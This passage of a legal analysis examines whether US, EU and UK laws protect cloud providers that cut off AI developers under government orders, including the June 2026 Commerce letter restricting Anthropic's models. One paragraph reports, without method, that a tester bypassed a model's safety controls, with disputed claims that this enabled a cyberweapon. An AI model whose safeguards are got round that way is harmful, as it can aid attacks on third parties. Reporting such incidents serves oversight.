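Critics of immunity argued that the lawsuits enforced a rule the companies already knew. The Wiretap Act specified which document they had to demand, and the prospect of damages gave their lawyers a reason to refuse anything less. Opponents said that immunity undermined the penalties meant to deter unlawful intrusions on individual liberties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008*. If Congress grants immunity to companies that complied with an unlawful request, other companies have less reason to resist such requests in the future.

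Supporters replied that intelligence agencies depend on private companies, which would hesitate to help in an emergency if they might later face ruinous lawsuits. The companies had received written assurances from senior officials soon after the attacks of 11 September, but could not defend themselves properly while the government kept those assurances secret. Supporters thought anyone who objected to the surveillance should sue the government, which had ordered it.

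Secrecy justifies letting a judge examine the documents in private, but it does not fully explain why Congress needed a special rule for the 2001–2007 programme. The second ground in section 1885a already protected a company with a valid Wiretap Act certification, so the special rule mattered only if some of the letters did not meet that standard. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2007 that most of the letters described the programme as lawful in the Attorney General's judgment, but that one relied on the judgment of the President's lawyer. Under the special rule, the letter need only state that someone had determined the programme to be lawful.

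Congress could have chosen a narrower shield. One Senate amendment before Congress in 2008 would have had the surveillance court decide whether a company had "an objectively reasonable belief" that compliance was lawful. Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed making the government the defendant in place of the companies. Either approach would have protected a company that behaved reasonably and still let a court examine what had happened.

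The supporters' suggestion to sue the government did not work well. On the day it upheld the companies' immunity, the Ninth Circuit revived *Jewel v. NSA*, in which AT&T customers were suing the government over the same surveillance. The case failed in 2021 because the customers could not show with usable evidence that the NSA had collected their communications. A developer would not have this problem, because it would know that its cluster had stopped, but it would still need a law that let it recover money from the government.

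### Shields for reporting and sharing information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 bars suits against companies for monitoring their systems for attacks or for sharing technical signs of an attack with the government or one another. A company does not need a government order or proof of good faith to be protected, but it must follow the Act's procedures, such as removing personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

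The Act also lets a company use defensive measures on its own systems, such as blocking malicious traffic, but gives it no liability protection for doing so. If a cloud provider reports that a customer's model is attacking a power company and shuts down the customer's cluster, the Act can protect the report, but the provider would need another source of legal protection for the shutdown.

This shield is also temporary. By late November 2026, the Act had lapsed twice and was due to expire again on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A provision in the House's annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not passed its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If the Act expires, companies stay protected for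 information they shared beforehand but not for anything they share during the gap.

The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to report suspicious transactions. Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(3), a bank is not liable to anyone for making such a report or for not telling the customer about it. The section covers both mandatory and voluntary reports, and it bars claims under "any contract". A cloud provider would want the same wording in a shield for suspension orders, because its customer would mainly sue for breach of contract.

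Courts disagree about whether the bank must act in good faith to receive immunity. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit required a good-faith suspicion that the customer had broken the law. The Second Circuit found no such requirement in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), because the statute does not mention it. Under the Second Circuit's reading, a bank can have a lawsuit over a report dismissed even if it made the report maliciously.

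The reporting shield does not cover closing the customer's account. Police sometimes want a suspicious account to stay open so that they can trace the money. Congress later added 31 U.S.C. 5333, which protects a bank from liability under the Bank Secrecy Act for keeping the account open at their written request.

### The President's power over communications facilities

Section 606(d) of the Communications Act resembles a suspension order more closely than the surveillance laws do, because it lets the President stop a service by closing communications facilities.

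The section's liability exemption applies to a different power. Under subsection (a), the President can order carriers during a war to give essential communications priority over other traffic. A carrier that obeys is exempt from penalties, obligations and liabilities under existing law "by reason of giving preference or priority". Telephone companies needed this exemption because the Communications Act generally forbids them to favour one customer unreasonably over another. Subsection (d) provides no equivalent exemption for a company whose facility the President closes.

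A court could infer from this silence that Congress knew how to protect carriers and chose not to do so for closures. It could also infer that Congress saw no need, because ordinary contract law already excuses a company that the government has forced to close. Under either reading, the company has no statutory immunity, and the owner's compensation under subsection (e) does not prevent customers from suing.

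The exemption in subsection (a) would not help most cloud providers, because it applies only to carriers under the Communications Act. It also might not protect a carrier that cut off a customer entirely, because giving others priority normally means only delaying that customer's service.

### Whether any of these laws covers a suspension

The surveillance immunities protect a company for "providing information, facilities, or assistance". The Attorney General needs one of five grounds to issue a certificate, and none fits an order to stop serving a customer. That obstacle would remain even if cutting off a developer counted as assistance to the agency that ordered it. A provider could argue that it does, since the definition in section 1885 includes "another form of assistance". Section 702 weakens this argument because the government's directives under it must request help in a way that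 causes minimal interference with the service to the target.

Suppose the provider disconnects the cluster for four hours to install surveillance equipment that a section 702 directive requires, and the developer loses about $280,000 of computing at the lease price. The immunity should cover that loss because the provider could not give the required help without the interruption. It would not cover a two-month suspension whose purpose was to stop the developer's work.

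The provider's best argument from the statutory text relies on the good-faith defences in sections 2520(d) and 2707(e), but a court would probably reject it. The defences protect reliance on a court order or statutory authorisation against civil actions under the surveillance chapter "or any other law". Read literally, those words could include a contract suit over a cluster that a judge had ordered the provider to switch off. However, both defences appear in sections about damages for unlawful access to communications, and the U.S. Code heading for the companion immunity in section 2703(e) refers to "a Provider Disclosing Information". Congress would also have had little reason to write section 707 or the other shields for complying companies if the defences covered every act under a court order or statute.

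Congress has, however, given communications companies immunity for cutting off a customer in one narrow case. Under 18 U.S.C. 1084(d), a common carrier must stop service after a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that a customer is using the line for illegal gambling. The carrier must first give the customer reasonable notice, and it owes no damages for complying. The customer can ask a court or the relevant agency to restore the service. A cloud provider renting out AI clusters cannot use this immunity, because it is not acting as a common carrier and the orders discussed here do not concern gambling.

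## Sanctions and export-control law: orders to stop dealing with a customer

Sanctions law is the closest existing match for a suspension order because it regularly requires companies to refuse service to a particular customer. By contrast, a supplier under the Defense Production Act usually breaks one contract to perform another, and a provider under surveillance law hands over information while the service continues. A bank or exporter that obeys a sanctions order stops performing, so Congress had to decide what happens to the contract. It gave companies that obey emergency sanctions two broad protections, but no comparable protection to companies that obey export controls, which the Commerce Department used to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

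### The two protections in IEEPA

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress passed in 1977. It lets the President "prevent or prohibit" dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The protections for companies that obey such orders are in 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(3), under *Presidential authorities*.

Under the first sentence, complying with an instruction issued under the Act is "a full acquittance and discharge for all purposes" of the person's obligation, to the extent of the compliance. If IEEPA had authorised the two-month order in the running example, this discharge would defeat the developer's contract claims for the $30 million and the $400 million. As with section 707, the provider would not have to show that it had acted in good faith or that the order was unforeseeable.

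The contract would still determine who bears the $100 million in fees, but a sanctions order could complicate a refund. If the Treasury Department froze the developer's property, the provider would normally have to hold prepaid fees in a blocked, interest-bearing account, rather than return them, until the Treasury allowed their release. The developer would still own the money but could not spend it on another cluster.

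The second sentence protects people from liability "in any court" for anything they do or fail to do in good faith while relying on the Act or an instruction under it. This protection covers tort claims and helps a provider that honestly misunderstands an instruction. The provider must prove its good faith to get this wider protection.

The second sentence might also defeat a claim for prepaid fees. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act covers "damages or penalties", while IEEPA bars liability "for or with respect to" the act or omission. A provider could argue that a refund claim is "with respect to" its failure to supply the cluster. The developer would answer that it is suing because the provider kept the money, which no order required.

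Section 707 expressly covers an order that a court later strikes down, but neither of these sentences does. The first sentence requires an instruction "issued under" the Act, which an unauthorised instruction arguably is not. The second is more useful here because it protects people who rely on the government in good faith, and that protection would achieve little if it failed whenever the government had made a legal mistake.

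### The wartime origins

Congress took much of this wording from the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. During the First World War, the government could make an American who owed money to a German creditor pay a federal official, the Alien Property Custodian, instead. The Act treated that payment as a discharge of the debt, because the creditor might otherwise have demanded the same money after the war.

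Section 5(b)(2) of the Trading with the Enemy Act limits its discharge to payments, deliveries and other transfers of property. A cloud provider that switches off a customer's cluster transfers nothing, so it would have to rely on the separate good-faith clause in the same paragraph. In IEEPA, Congress replaced the list of transfers with the word "compliance", so the discharge also protects someone who merely stops performing. IEEPA kept the older Act's phrase "the person making the same", which made sense when "the same" was a payment.

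The 1917 Act contains two other shields, both in section 7. Subsection (e) protects anything done or omitted under a presidential order and has no good-faith condition. Subsection (b) applies when a customer sues a company for ceasing to perform its contract. If the President has notified the company that he has reasonable ground to believe the customer is an enemy, the notice is a prima facie defence, which succeeds unless the customer produces evidence to defeat it.

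That notice would help a cloud provider, because the provider could show the judge one document instead of proving that the President was right about the customer. However, a developer is not an enemy as the Act defines the term, and the Act's main economic powers, in section 5(b), are no longer available in peacetime. Presidents could use them in any declared emergency from 1933 until 1977, when the U.S. Congress confined them to wartime and passed IEEPA for other emergencies.

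### Why IEEPA leaves out most domestic developers

The President can use IEEPA only after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat. The threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from outside the country, according to the U.S. Code's *Unusual and extraordinary threat; declaration of national emergency; exercise of Presidential authorities* (2000). Any transaction the President prohibits must also involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

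Suppose an American-owned developer rents a cluster in Texas and is training a model that officials think the developer cannot control. The danger comes from inside the United States, and no foreigner has an obvious interest in the lease. The government would have a stronger legal case if it feared that a foreign state was about to steal the model, but it would still need to identify property in which a foreign party has an interest.

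Courts have sometimes accepted a fairly indirect foreign interest in property. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the Treasury had frozen the assets of an Illinois charity while investigating suspected links to terrorism. The charity argued that it was an American corporation and owned the money itself. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, looked at who would benefit from the money and held that foreigners could have an interest in it.

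The government might use that reasoning against a developer partly owned by a foreign state fund. If a small foreign shareholding were enough, though, IEEPA would reach almost every large American company, and the foreign-interest condition would exclude very little. The Supreme Court's recent refusal to let the President impose tariffs under IEEPA suggests it would examine such a reading closely.

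IEEPA could quite easily support suspending service to a developer with a real foreign connection. Congress amended it in 2001 to let the President block property during an investigation, so officials could stop the service before establishing the facts. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, but it finds IEEPA a poor basis for restricting access to an American company's models. One existing emergency concerns foreign adversaries and American information technology, but the order declaring it was aimed at imports.

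IEEPA also bars the President from stopping the import or export of "information or informational materials". A developer could argue that this exception covers its model's answers. The argument would not help much against an order telling a cloud provider to stop renting chips to the developer, because computing capacity is not itself information.

### What the Export Control Reform Act leaves out

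The Commerce Department now controls exports of most civilian technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act has no equivalent of either IEEPA protection. In the text of the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), only two provisions come close:

- Section 4820(g) has the heading "Immunity", but it concerns people who refuse to give evidence because it might incriminate them.
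- Section 4842(a)(1)(F) releases Americans from honouring a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay a seller) if it contains a condition supporting certain foreign boycotts.

The second provision shows that Congress knew how to end a private payment obligation when it wanted to. For ordinary exports, section 4812(c) requires the President to impose controls whether or not a sale is made under a purchase order or other contract. A supplier therefore cannot use its contract to excuse an illegal export, but the Act does not address the supplier's liability to the customer it stops supplying.

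This gap may be accidental. Before August 2018, the department maintained its export regulations under IEEPA because an older export statute had lapsed. A company that obeyed them could argue that it was complying with a regulation "issued under" IEEPA and claim both protections. The 2018 Act gave the regulations their own statutory basis and kept existing orders in force, but did not carry over the shield.

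A provider could argue that the old protection applies because the legal authorities listed for part 744 of the export regulations still include IEEPA. If a letter under part 744 rests partly on IEEPA, the provider could claim that it relied on an IEEPA instruction. That claim would be weak if the letter cited only the 2018 Act, and the provider would still have to address the requirements of a declared emergency and a foreign interest.

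The penalties make it risky to disobey while a court considers the question. The department can fine a violator $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For two months of service at $50 million a month, the fine could reach $200 million, more than the $130 million the developer might recover for breach of contract. Wilful violations can also lead to prison. A sensible provider would obey the order and rely on its suspension clause or on the common-law excuse of impracticability.

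The developer would also have trouble challenging the order. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to contest a federal agency's action. The developer could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but that is harder than showing that it acted unreasonably.

### Whether export controls reach a domestic lease

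The 2018 Act mainly covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but also the release of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. An American provider that rents a cluster in Texas to an American developer normally does none of these things. The requirement of a foreign connection is therefore as much of an obstacle here as under IEEPA.

The Act contains one broader power. Under section 4813(d) and (e), the department can notify an American company individually that it needs a licence for activities that may support the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The power covers services as well as goods, and the text does not clearly require an export. The department might use this power if a developer was training a model to help someone design a biological weapon. It would be much harder to apply the power to a general-purpose model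 that users might someday misuse.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to export or transfer the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

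The document was an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The department does not normally publish them, so if it sent one to a cloud provider, the developer might learn that its cluster had been shut off without seeing the reason.

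Officials acted after another company reported that it had bypassed Fable's safety controls. Rozenshtein cites reports that the company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. He said the bypass made a cyberweapon usable. Anthropic said that the tester had found only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

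The government may have had another reason for the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

Amazon's reported part in these events matters for any future shield. A company may have good reason to warn officials about a customer's model, and the law should not discourage such warnings. But it may also compete with that customer or have a more profitable use for its machines. If Amazon had later received an order to stop renting computers to Anthropic, Anthropic could have argued that Amazon helped bring about the order and should not benefit from it. A court would have to consider that history when assessing good faith under IEEPA's second sentence, but the discharge in the first sentence has no good-faith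 test.

The department relaxed the order on 26 June. Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, whose users had to wait until the department lifted the remaining restriction.

### Criticism and defence of the order

The main legal objection was that using a model over the internet is not an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that a 2016 department rule had excluded merely potential access to technology from what counts as a "release". Mayer Brown adds that three department advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House had passed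 a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought the department lacked this power.

The letter's stated legal basis raised further doubts. The department cited 15 CFR 744.22, which covers military-intelligence users in specified countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter restricted access for foreigners of every nationality. The department also cited section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which allows it to impose interim controls by informing a single person. But that section applies to technology the government has identified through a process that must include public notice and comment. If the models had not gone through that process, the section gave the department little support.

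The same section forbids controls on anything that falls within IEEPA's exception for informational materials. Sections 4813(b) and 4817(b)(4) of the 2018 Act carry this exception over, with some qualifications, although the Harvard Law Review essay says the export regulations lack it. So even if the government relied only on export law, a court would have to decide whether a model or its answers are informational materials.

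Rozenshtein nonetheless considered the department's authority plausible. The Act's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If foreign users could make Fable write tools for cyberattacks, some of its answers might qualify as technology. A ban on all foreign access would then be a precaution, because filters could not reliably stop those answers. The government could also argue that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting large numbers of its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay replies that the department named the models themselves, not any particular type of answer.

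Hoefer identifies a policy disagreement beneath the legal one. Anthropic's defence assumes that the government should restrict a model only if it lets adversaries do something they could not already do with other models. Officials may think a dangerous capability justifies control even if other models already have it, since nobody can take it back once it has spread. This second view would expose providers to more orders, because nearly every advanced model has some ability that officials could call sensitive.

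### Who sued, and who did not

Anthropic's customers lost access without warning. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), the company had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and security teams were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems. On 14 June more than a hundred technology executives, including some from Adobe, Google and Zoom, asked the administration to lift the ban.

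One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion is a US company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable 5. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under both the 2018 Act and IEEPA.

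Legion relied on its contract with Anthropic to show that the order had harmed it, but it sued the government rather than Anthropic. This makes sense for a customer that mainly wants its service back, because even if it won damages from the supplier, the supplier would still have to obey the order. A customer that had already lost a large sum would have more reason to sue the supplier, and the 2018 Act would not prevent that. Anthropic would then have had to rely on its contract terms or on impracticability as a defense. Either defense would have been weakest against customers with no foreign users, because the order did not require Anthropic to cut them off.

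A cloud company that resells a developer's models would have no order of its own to show its customers, because the June letter bound Anthropic, not its resellers. The company would have to argue that its supplier's failure made performance impracticable, or rely on a clause in its terms about models that become unavailable. Even IEEPA's discharge from liability might not help, because it protects a person who complies with an instruction, and the reseller has only lost its supply.

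The letter also did not release Anthropic from its own leases. It restricted what Anthropic could do with two models and did not stop any provider from supplying machines. A developer in that position may lose the revenue from a model and still owe the full rent on the cluster that ran it. Anthropic could at least use its machines for other models, which a developer with only one product could not do.

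### When the provider is the target

Sometimes the government suspects the cloud company itself. The US government suspects Megaspeed International of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Singapore-based company rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

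The department could go further with a company like this by adding it to the Entity List, its public list of foreign businesses that suppliers need a licence to provide with controlled American technology. The provider might then be unable to buy replacement chips. Over time it would struggle to keep its promises to customers, and those who had done nothing wrong would lose service because of the provider's conduct.

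A provider that had broken export rules would be at fault, so it could not rely on impracticability and would probably have to compensate its customers. A provider the government had listed by mistake would have a better case. Nvidia, a supplier, stopped selling a month after a request for records. Such a request does not oblige anyone to stop a sale, so IEEPA's discharge would not cover that decision even if it applied to export controls.

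The department's new rule on remote access, published on 19 November 2026, puts more providers at risk. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to give companies based in China or certain other countries a large amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of a chip's computing capacity, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that the department can combine the capacity of linked data centres, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's machines between buildings.

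Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A provider without a licence when that period ends on 17 February 2027 must reduce the customer's computing power to the threshold or stop serving it, even if the lease has several years left. The customer might argue that the provider applied too late or gave the department incomplete information. Because the 2018 Act contains no discharge, the result would depend on the contract and on whichever country's law governs it.

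The Cloud Security Act, pending in Congress since June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors said companies needed legal clarity to make such reports. As with the existing shields for reporting, this permission would not cover cutting off the customer.

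### The European and British models

European sanctions on Russia protect companies in two ways that American law does not. Since late 2025, Regulation 833/2014, which restricts trade with Russia, has restricted the supply of some AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government and companies established in Russia. A European cloud provider may therefore have to abandon a contract with a Russian AI developer.

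Article 10 of the regulation mainly protects a company that broke the sanctions but did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was doing so. A provider that unknowingly served a banned customer through an intermediary could rely on it. A companion law, Regulation 269/2014, which freezes the assets of listed people and companies, protects a company that wrongly refuses service. Under its Article 10, someone who freezes or withholds assets in the good-faith belief that the law requires it is not liable unless the customer proves negligence. If a provider froze a company's account only because its name was similar to a listed company's, the customer could recover by showing that the provider had not made basic checks.

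Article 11 of Regulation 833/2014, a no-claims clause, goes further than IEEPA. It forbids anyone to satisfy a claim by a Russian person over a contract that the sanctions affected "directly or indirectly, in whole or in part". This includes claims for compensation or under guarantees. The claimant has to prove that the clause does not apply, so the provider need not prove its own good faith.

The no-claims clause also prohibits a provider from paying voluntarily, whereas a provider protected by a defence or an immunity could waive that protection and pay. For example, a provider that hopes to win back a Russian developer's business when the sanctions end would break the law by paying to settle the developer's claim. This prohibition protects European companies from pressure to compensate sanctioned customers, who might have assets or influence to use against them elsewhere.

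The United Kingdom uses a simpler rule. Section 44 of the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 protects a person from civil proceedings over anything they did, or did not do, in the reasonable belief that they were complying with sanctions regulations. A provider's belief can be mistaken, but it must be reasonable as well as honest. If the regulations covered only model training and the provider also stopped the developer's public service, the provider would need to show that a reasonable company could have read them that way. The section does not ban paying claims.

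British sanctions law also lacks IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement. In 2022 the government sanctioned Graham Phillips, a British video blogger who had supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the High Court upheld the decision in 2024. Ministers need a purpose that the Act permits, such as national security or foreign policy, but need not declare an emergency. In principle, they could write regulations that covered a British developer, although using sanctions law against a company over a domestic safety problem would invite a legal challenge.

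| Law | What the provider has to show | What happens to the customer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA, first sentence | It complied with an instruction under the Act | The provider's duty is discharged, so there is no breach |
| IEEPA, second sentence | It relied on the Act or an instruction in good faith | The provider is not liable in contract or tort |
| Export Control Reform Act | No statutory shield | The contract and common law decide |
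| EU Regulation 269/2014, Article 10 | It withheld assets in good faith | It fails unless the customer proves negligence |
| EU Regulation 833/2014, Article 11 | The sanctions affected the contract | Nobody may pay a claim by a Russian person |
| UK 2018 Act, section 44 | It reasonably believed that it was complying | The provider faces no civil liability |

The no-claims clause would be the hardest of these rules to justify in a domestic suspension. It would probably stop the developer in the running example from recovering any of the $530 million, possibly including fees it had paid in advance. European legislators accepted that result for Russian claimants because the sanctions were meant to put economic pressure on Russia. But an agency that suspends a domestic developer for two months to check a model may find that the model was safe. The British test in section 44 suits that situation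 better, because it protects a provider that makes an understandable mistake but lets the developer sue over an unreasonable one. Like IEEPA, however, section 44 does not compensate a developer that loses its claim.

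## Informal requests, over-compliance and promises not to enforce

Most of the shields and excuses described so far depend on an order or other official document. Officials can often get a company to act with less, such as a phone call or a social media post. A provider that cuts off a developer on that basis, or does more than a formal order requires, may have no excuse that a court will accept.

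### When an official telephones

In November 2010, staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon about WikiLeaks, which was using Amazon's servers to publish leaked American diplomatic cables. Amazon stopped hosting the site the next day. The company denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service.

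A provider has good reason to attribute a shut-off to a breach of contract, because it needs no government order if the customer really has broken the contract. AWS's terms would also allow a shut-off on a government request alone, but CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI would not.

If the contract has no relevant clause, the provider has to show that an order prevented it from performing. Under the official comment on section 264 of the Restatement, courts should ignore technical distinctions between laws, regulations and orders. A spoken instruction could therefore count if the official had the power to give it, but a request does not count because the provider can refuse it. The court in *Eastern Air Lines* was more generous to informal demands, partly because the government could have imposed them formally. Without a halt statute, a provider can rarely show that the government could have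 formally ordered it to cut off an AI developer.

An official who phones a cloud provider and asks it to stop serving a developer may hint that the provider will lose its own government contracts if it refuses. This explains why the provider complied, but it could still have served the developer and accepted the loss of other business. A court would probably conclude that the provider had chosen one customer over another. The provider's good faith would matter only if it had reasonably understood the call as an order. Its case would be stronger if it had asked which law the official was using, requested the instruction in writing and told the developer about the call.

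A written order that arrives later may not cover the most important loss. Suppose the provider in the running example cuts the power after a call on Monday and receives a valid order on Thursday. Only about $5 million of the fees relates to those three days, but the developer loses all $30 million of its unsaved computation on Monday.

### Government pressure and the First Amendment

A developer may have a constitutional claim against the official who made the call. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), an Illinois sheriff wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop processing payments for Backpage, a website that carried adult advertisements. Both companies cut off the site within days. Backpage sued the sheriff, not Visa or Mastercard, and a federal appeals court ordered him to stop pressuring the companies.

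The Supreme Court confirmed the principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously let the claim proceed, holding that an official may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it in order to punish or suppress someone else's speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

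The developer must also prove that the pressure caused the shut-off. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that they had no standing to seek an injunction. The platforms had their own rules and had often acted on their own judgement, so the users could not link particular removals to particular officials. A developer that lost its cluster the day after a single call from an official would find causation easier to prove, unless the provider had already been planning to drop it.

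This claim can succeed only if officials were trying to punish or suppress speech. A call prompted solely by a dangerous training run would not normally meet that test. Even a developer that proves its claim may recover no money. On remand in *Vullo*, the appeals court held in 2025 that the regulator had qualified immunity from damages. The Supreme Court has also been unwilling to allow damages suits against federal officials for First Amendment retaliation, so an injunction is the more realistic remedy.

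Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a private decision counts as the government's when officials coerced it or encouraged it so strongly that they effectively made it. That finding would help the developer against the official, but not necessarily against the provider. In *Sutton v. Providence St. Joseph Medical Center* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that government compulsion alone does not usually make the company that complied liable for a constitutional violation. If federal officials applied the pressure, the developer faces a further obstacle, because in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to allow constitutional damages claims against a private company acting for the federal government.

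The developer's contract claim is therefore the main risk for the provider. Evidence of coercion makes the provider look less culpable, which may help it keep a limit on damages, but it does not replace the missing order. Acting as the government's instrument does not bring protection under *Yearsley* either, because an unlawful threat is not a valid authorisation.

### Cutting off more than the order requires

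A written order solves the problem only for the service it covers. Suppose an agency orders a provider to stop a training job that uses one fifth of a developer's cluster, while the rest answers questions from the developer's paying users. The provider closes the whole account for two months. The order causes the loss of the training work, but the developer also loses $400 million in revenue, nearly all of it because the provider shut down the rest of the cluster. The provider gives up $80 million in fees that it could have earned by leaving that part on.

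The provider might still defend the wider shut-off if it could not separate the two uses. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it could not quickly sort its users by nationality. A court would want to know how long separation would have taken. If engineers needed three days to isolate the training job, the provider could attribute a complete shut-off to the order for those three days, but not for the next eight weeks. The provider would have to prove what was technically possible because it is claiming the excuse.

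IEEPA or the British sanctions act can protect a provider that makes an honest mistake about the order's scope, but the mistake does not widen the Restatement's excuse. It could still defeat an allegation of wilful misconduct and so prevent recovery of the $400 million.

Providers may over-comply anyway because they fear penalties more than lawsuits. If an export-control order turned out to cover the whole cluster, continuing to serve the users could bring a fine of up to $160 million, twice the value of the service. Shutting everything off would cost the provider $80 million in fees. On these figures alone, over-compliance pays only if the provider thinks the maximum fine is more likely than not. The risk of prison or of angering a regulator would make many companies more cautious. An agency could reduce the problem by answering questions about an order's scope quickly and in writing.

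### An announcement broader than the order

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials announced more than the law allows. In a post on 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote on X that, effective immediately, nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces both posts.

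Amazon and Google supply the Pentagon and also provide Anthropic's cloud infrastructure. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Anthropic would lose the computing power it needed to operate if those companies could not do business with it.

The statute behind the announcement, 10 U.S.C. 3252, is much narrower. It concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or weapons. When buying such a system, the secretary may exclude a risky supplier or tell a contractor not to use that supplier as a subcontractor on it. The statute gives him no power over the contractor's other business.

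| Measure | What it covered | What it meant for a cloud provider with Pentagon contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Federal agencies' use of Anthropic's technology | No direct instruction |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | All commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic | Stop serving Anthropic, if read literally |
| Formal designation under section 3252, dated 3 March | Procurement for national security systems | Keep Anthropic's products out of that work |

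Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the designation allowed Microsoft to keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reported on 6 March that Google and Amazon had reached similar conclusions. Their statements were mainly about selling Claude to customers, but Google also said it could work with Anthropic on non-defence projects, which could include renting machines to Anthropic.

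Other companies were more cautious. Lockheed Martin promised to follow the President's and the Pentagon's direction and to look for other suppliers of language models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions.

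Microsoft also supported Anthropic in court. In its brief, Microsoft objected that contractors had to follow "vague and ill-defined directions", according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Microsoft backs Anthropic, urging a judge to halt Pentagon’s actions*. GeekWire's *Microsoft’s brief in Anthropic case shows new alliance* reports that Microsoft also criticised the Pentagon for giving itself six months to stop using Claude while making the designation effective immediately for contractors.

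### If a provider had obeyed the post

If Amazon had switched off Anthropic's machines on the evening of 27 February and Anthropic had sued for breach of contract, Amazon would have needed to show that the post was an order. At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer said he knew of no law that let the Pentagon end contracts over a company's unrelated dealings with Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Judge calls Pentagon's moves against AI firm Anthropic "troubling"*. Anthropic could have used that concession to argue that nothing had prevented Amazon from performing the contract.

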